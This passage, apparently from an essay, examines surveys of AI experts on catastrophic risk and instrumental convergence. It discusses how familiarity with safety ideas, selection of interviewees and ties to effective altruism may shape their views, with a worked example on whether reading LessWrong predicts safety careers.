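For the 2025 paper "Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?", Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These two numbers give a minimum for how many held the second view without knowing the term. If all 21 per cent who knew it were also among the 78 per cent who agreed, that leaves

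78 − 21 = 57 per cent

who thought researchers should be concerned but had never heard of one of the central ideas in Bostrom's book. Most of these experts evidently hadn't needed the rationalists' vocabulary. They may have known the idea without its name, as Hinton seems to have, or been thinking of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, which don't require a machine to seek power.

Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggested that better explanations of the basics would help. That may be right, but their lack of concern could also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who think the subject is nonsense have little reason to study its terms. Loosemore and Schmidhuber knew some of those terms in 2011 and weren't persuaded.

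The experts fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Uther had expressed the first view to Kruel more than a decade earlier. When a model gets much better at mathematics, a researcher in the first camp can conclude that it's a better tool, while a researcher in the second sees a more capable agent.

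### Asking people who already work on safety

People who chose to work on AI safety probably know what drew them in. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed a little over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, what it considered valuable work on the long-term future, and asked what had led them to it. The organisation and its advisers chose whom to ask, so they probably picked people they knew, who were likely to have read the same things and to have friends in common.

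Other groups of experts have similar links to effective altruism. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists on existential risk and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The specialists in AI gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. In one of the few direct tests of whether argument persuades people on this question, the two groups argued for months, with prizes for good arguments, and hardly changed their views.

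AI Impacts has also interviewed people about the evidence for AI risk, and warned that all the interviewees were already concerned about the risk and spent at least part of their working time trying to reduce it. They were experts, but they had an incentive to think the evidence was strong.

Safety researchers who have met the same people and read the same texts still disagree about some things. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected.

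Individual accounts can be more specific about the order of events. *Diary of a Doomer*, evidently by Bengio's former student David Krueger, describes starting a master's degree in deep learning in Montreal in 2013. He already feared that competition could drive people to replace themselves with AI piece by piece, and he knew that people in "some obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments. He thought those arguments were pretty good but wasn't convinced that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over. At the time, AI takeover was even more of a fringe topic than deep learning.

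Even hundreds of accounts like this would not show what difference the reading made. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 researchers in a field work on safety, and 60 of those 100 read LessWrong first. If 60 per cent of the other 9,900 had also read it, then 1 per cent of both readers and non-readers went into safety, and reading the site made no visible difference. If only 5 per cent of the others had read it, then 60 of 555 readers went into safety, or about 11 per cent, compared with 40 of 9,445 non-readers, or about 0.4 per cent. To tell these cases apart, a survey would also have to ask researchers who never went into safety what they had read. Even the larger gap could arise because people who enjoy arguing about superintelligence are drawn to both the site and the job.
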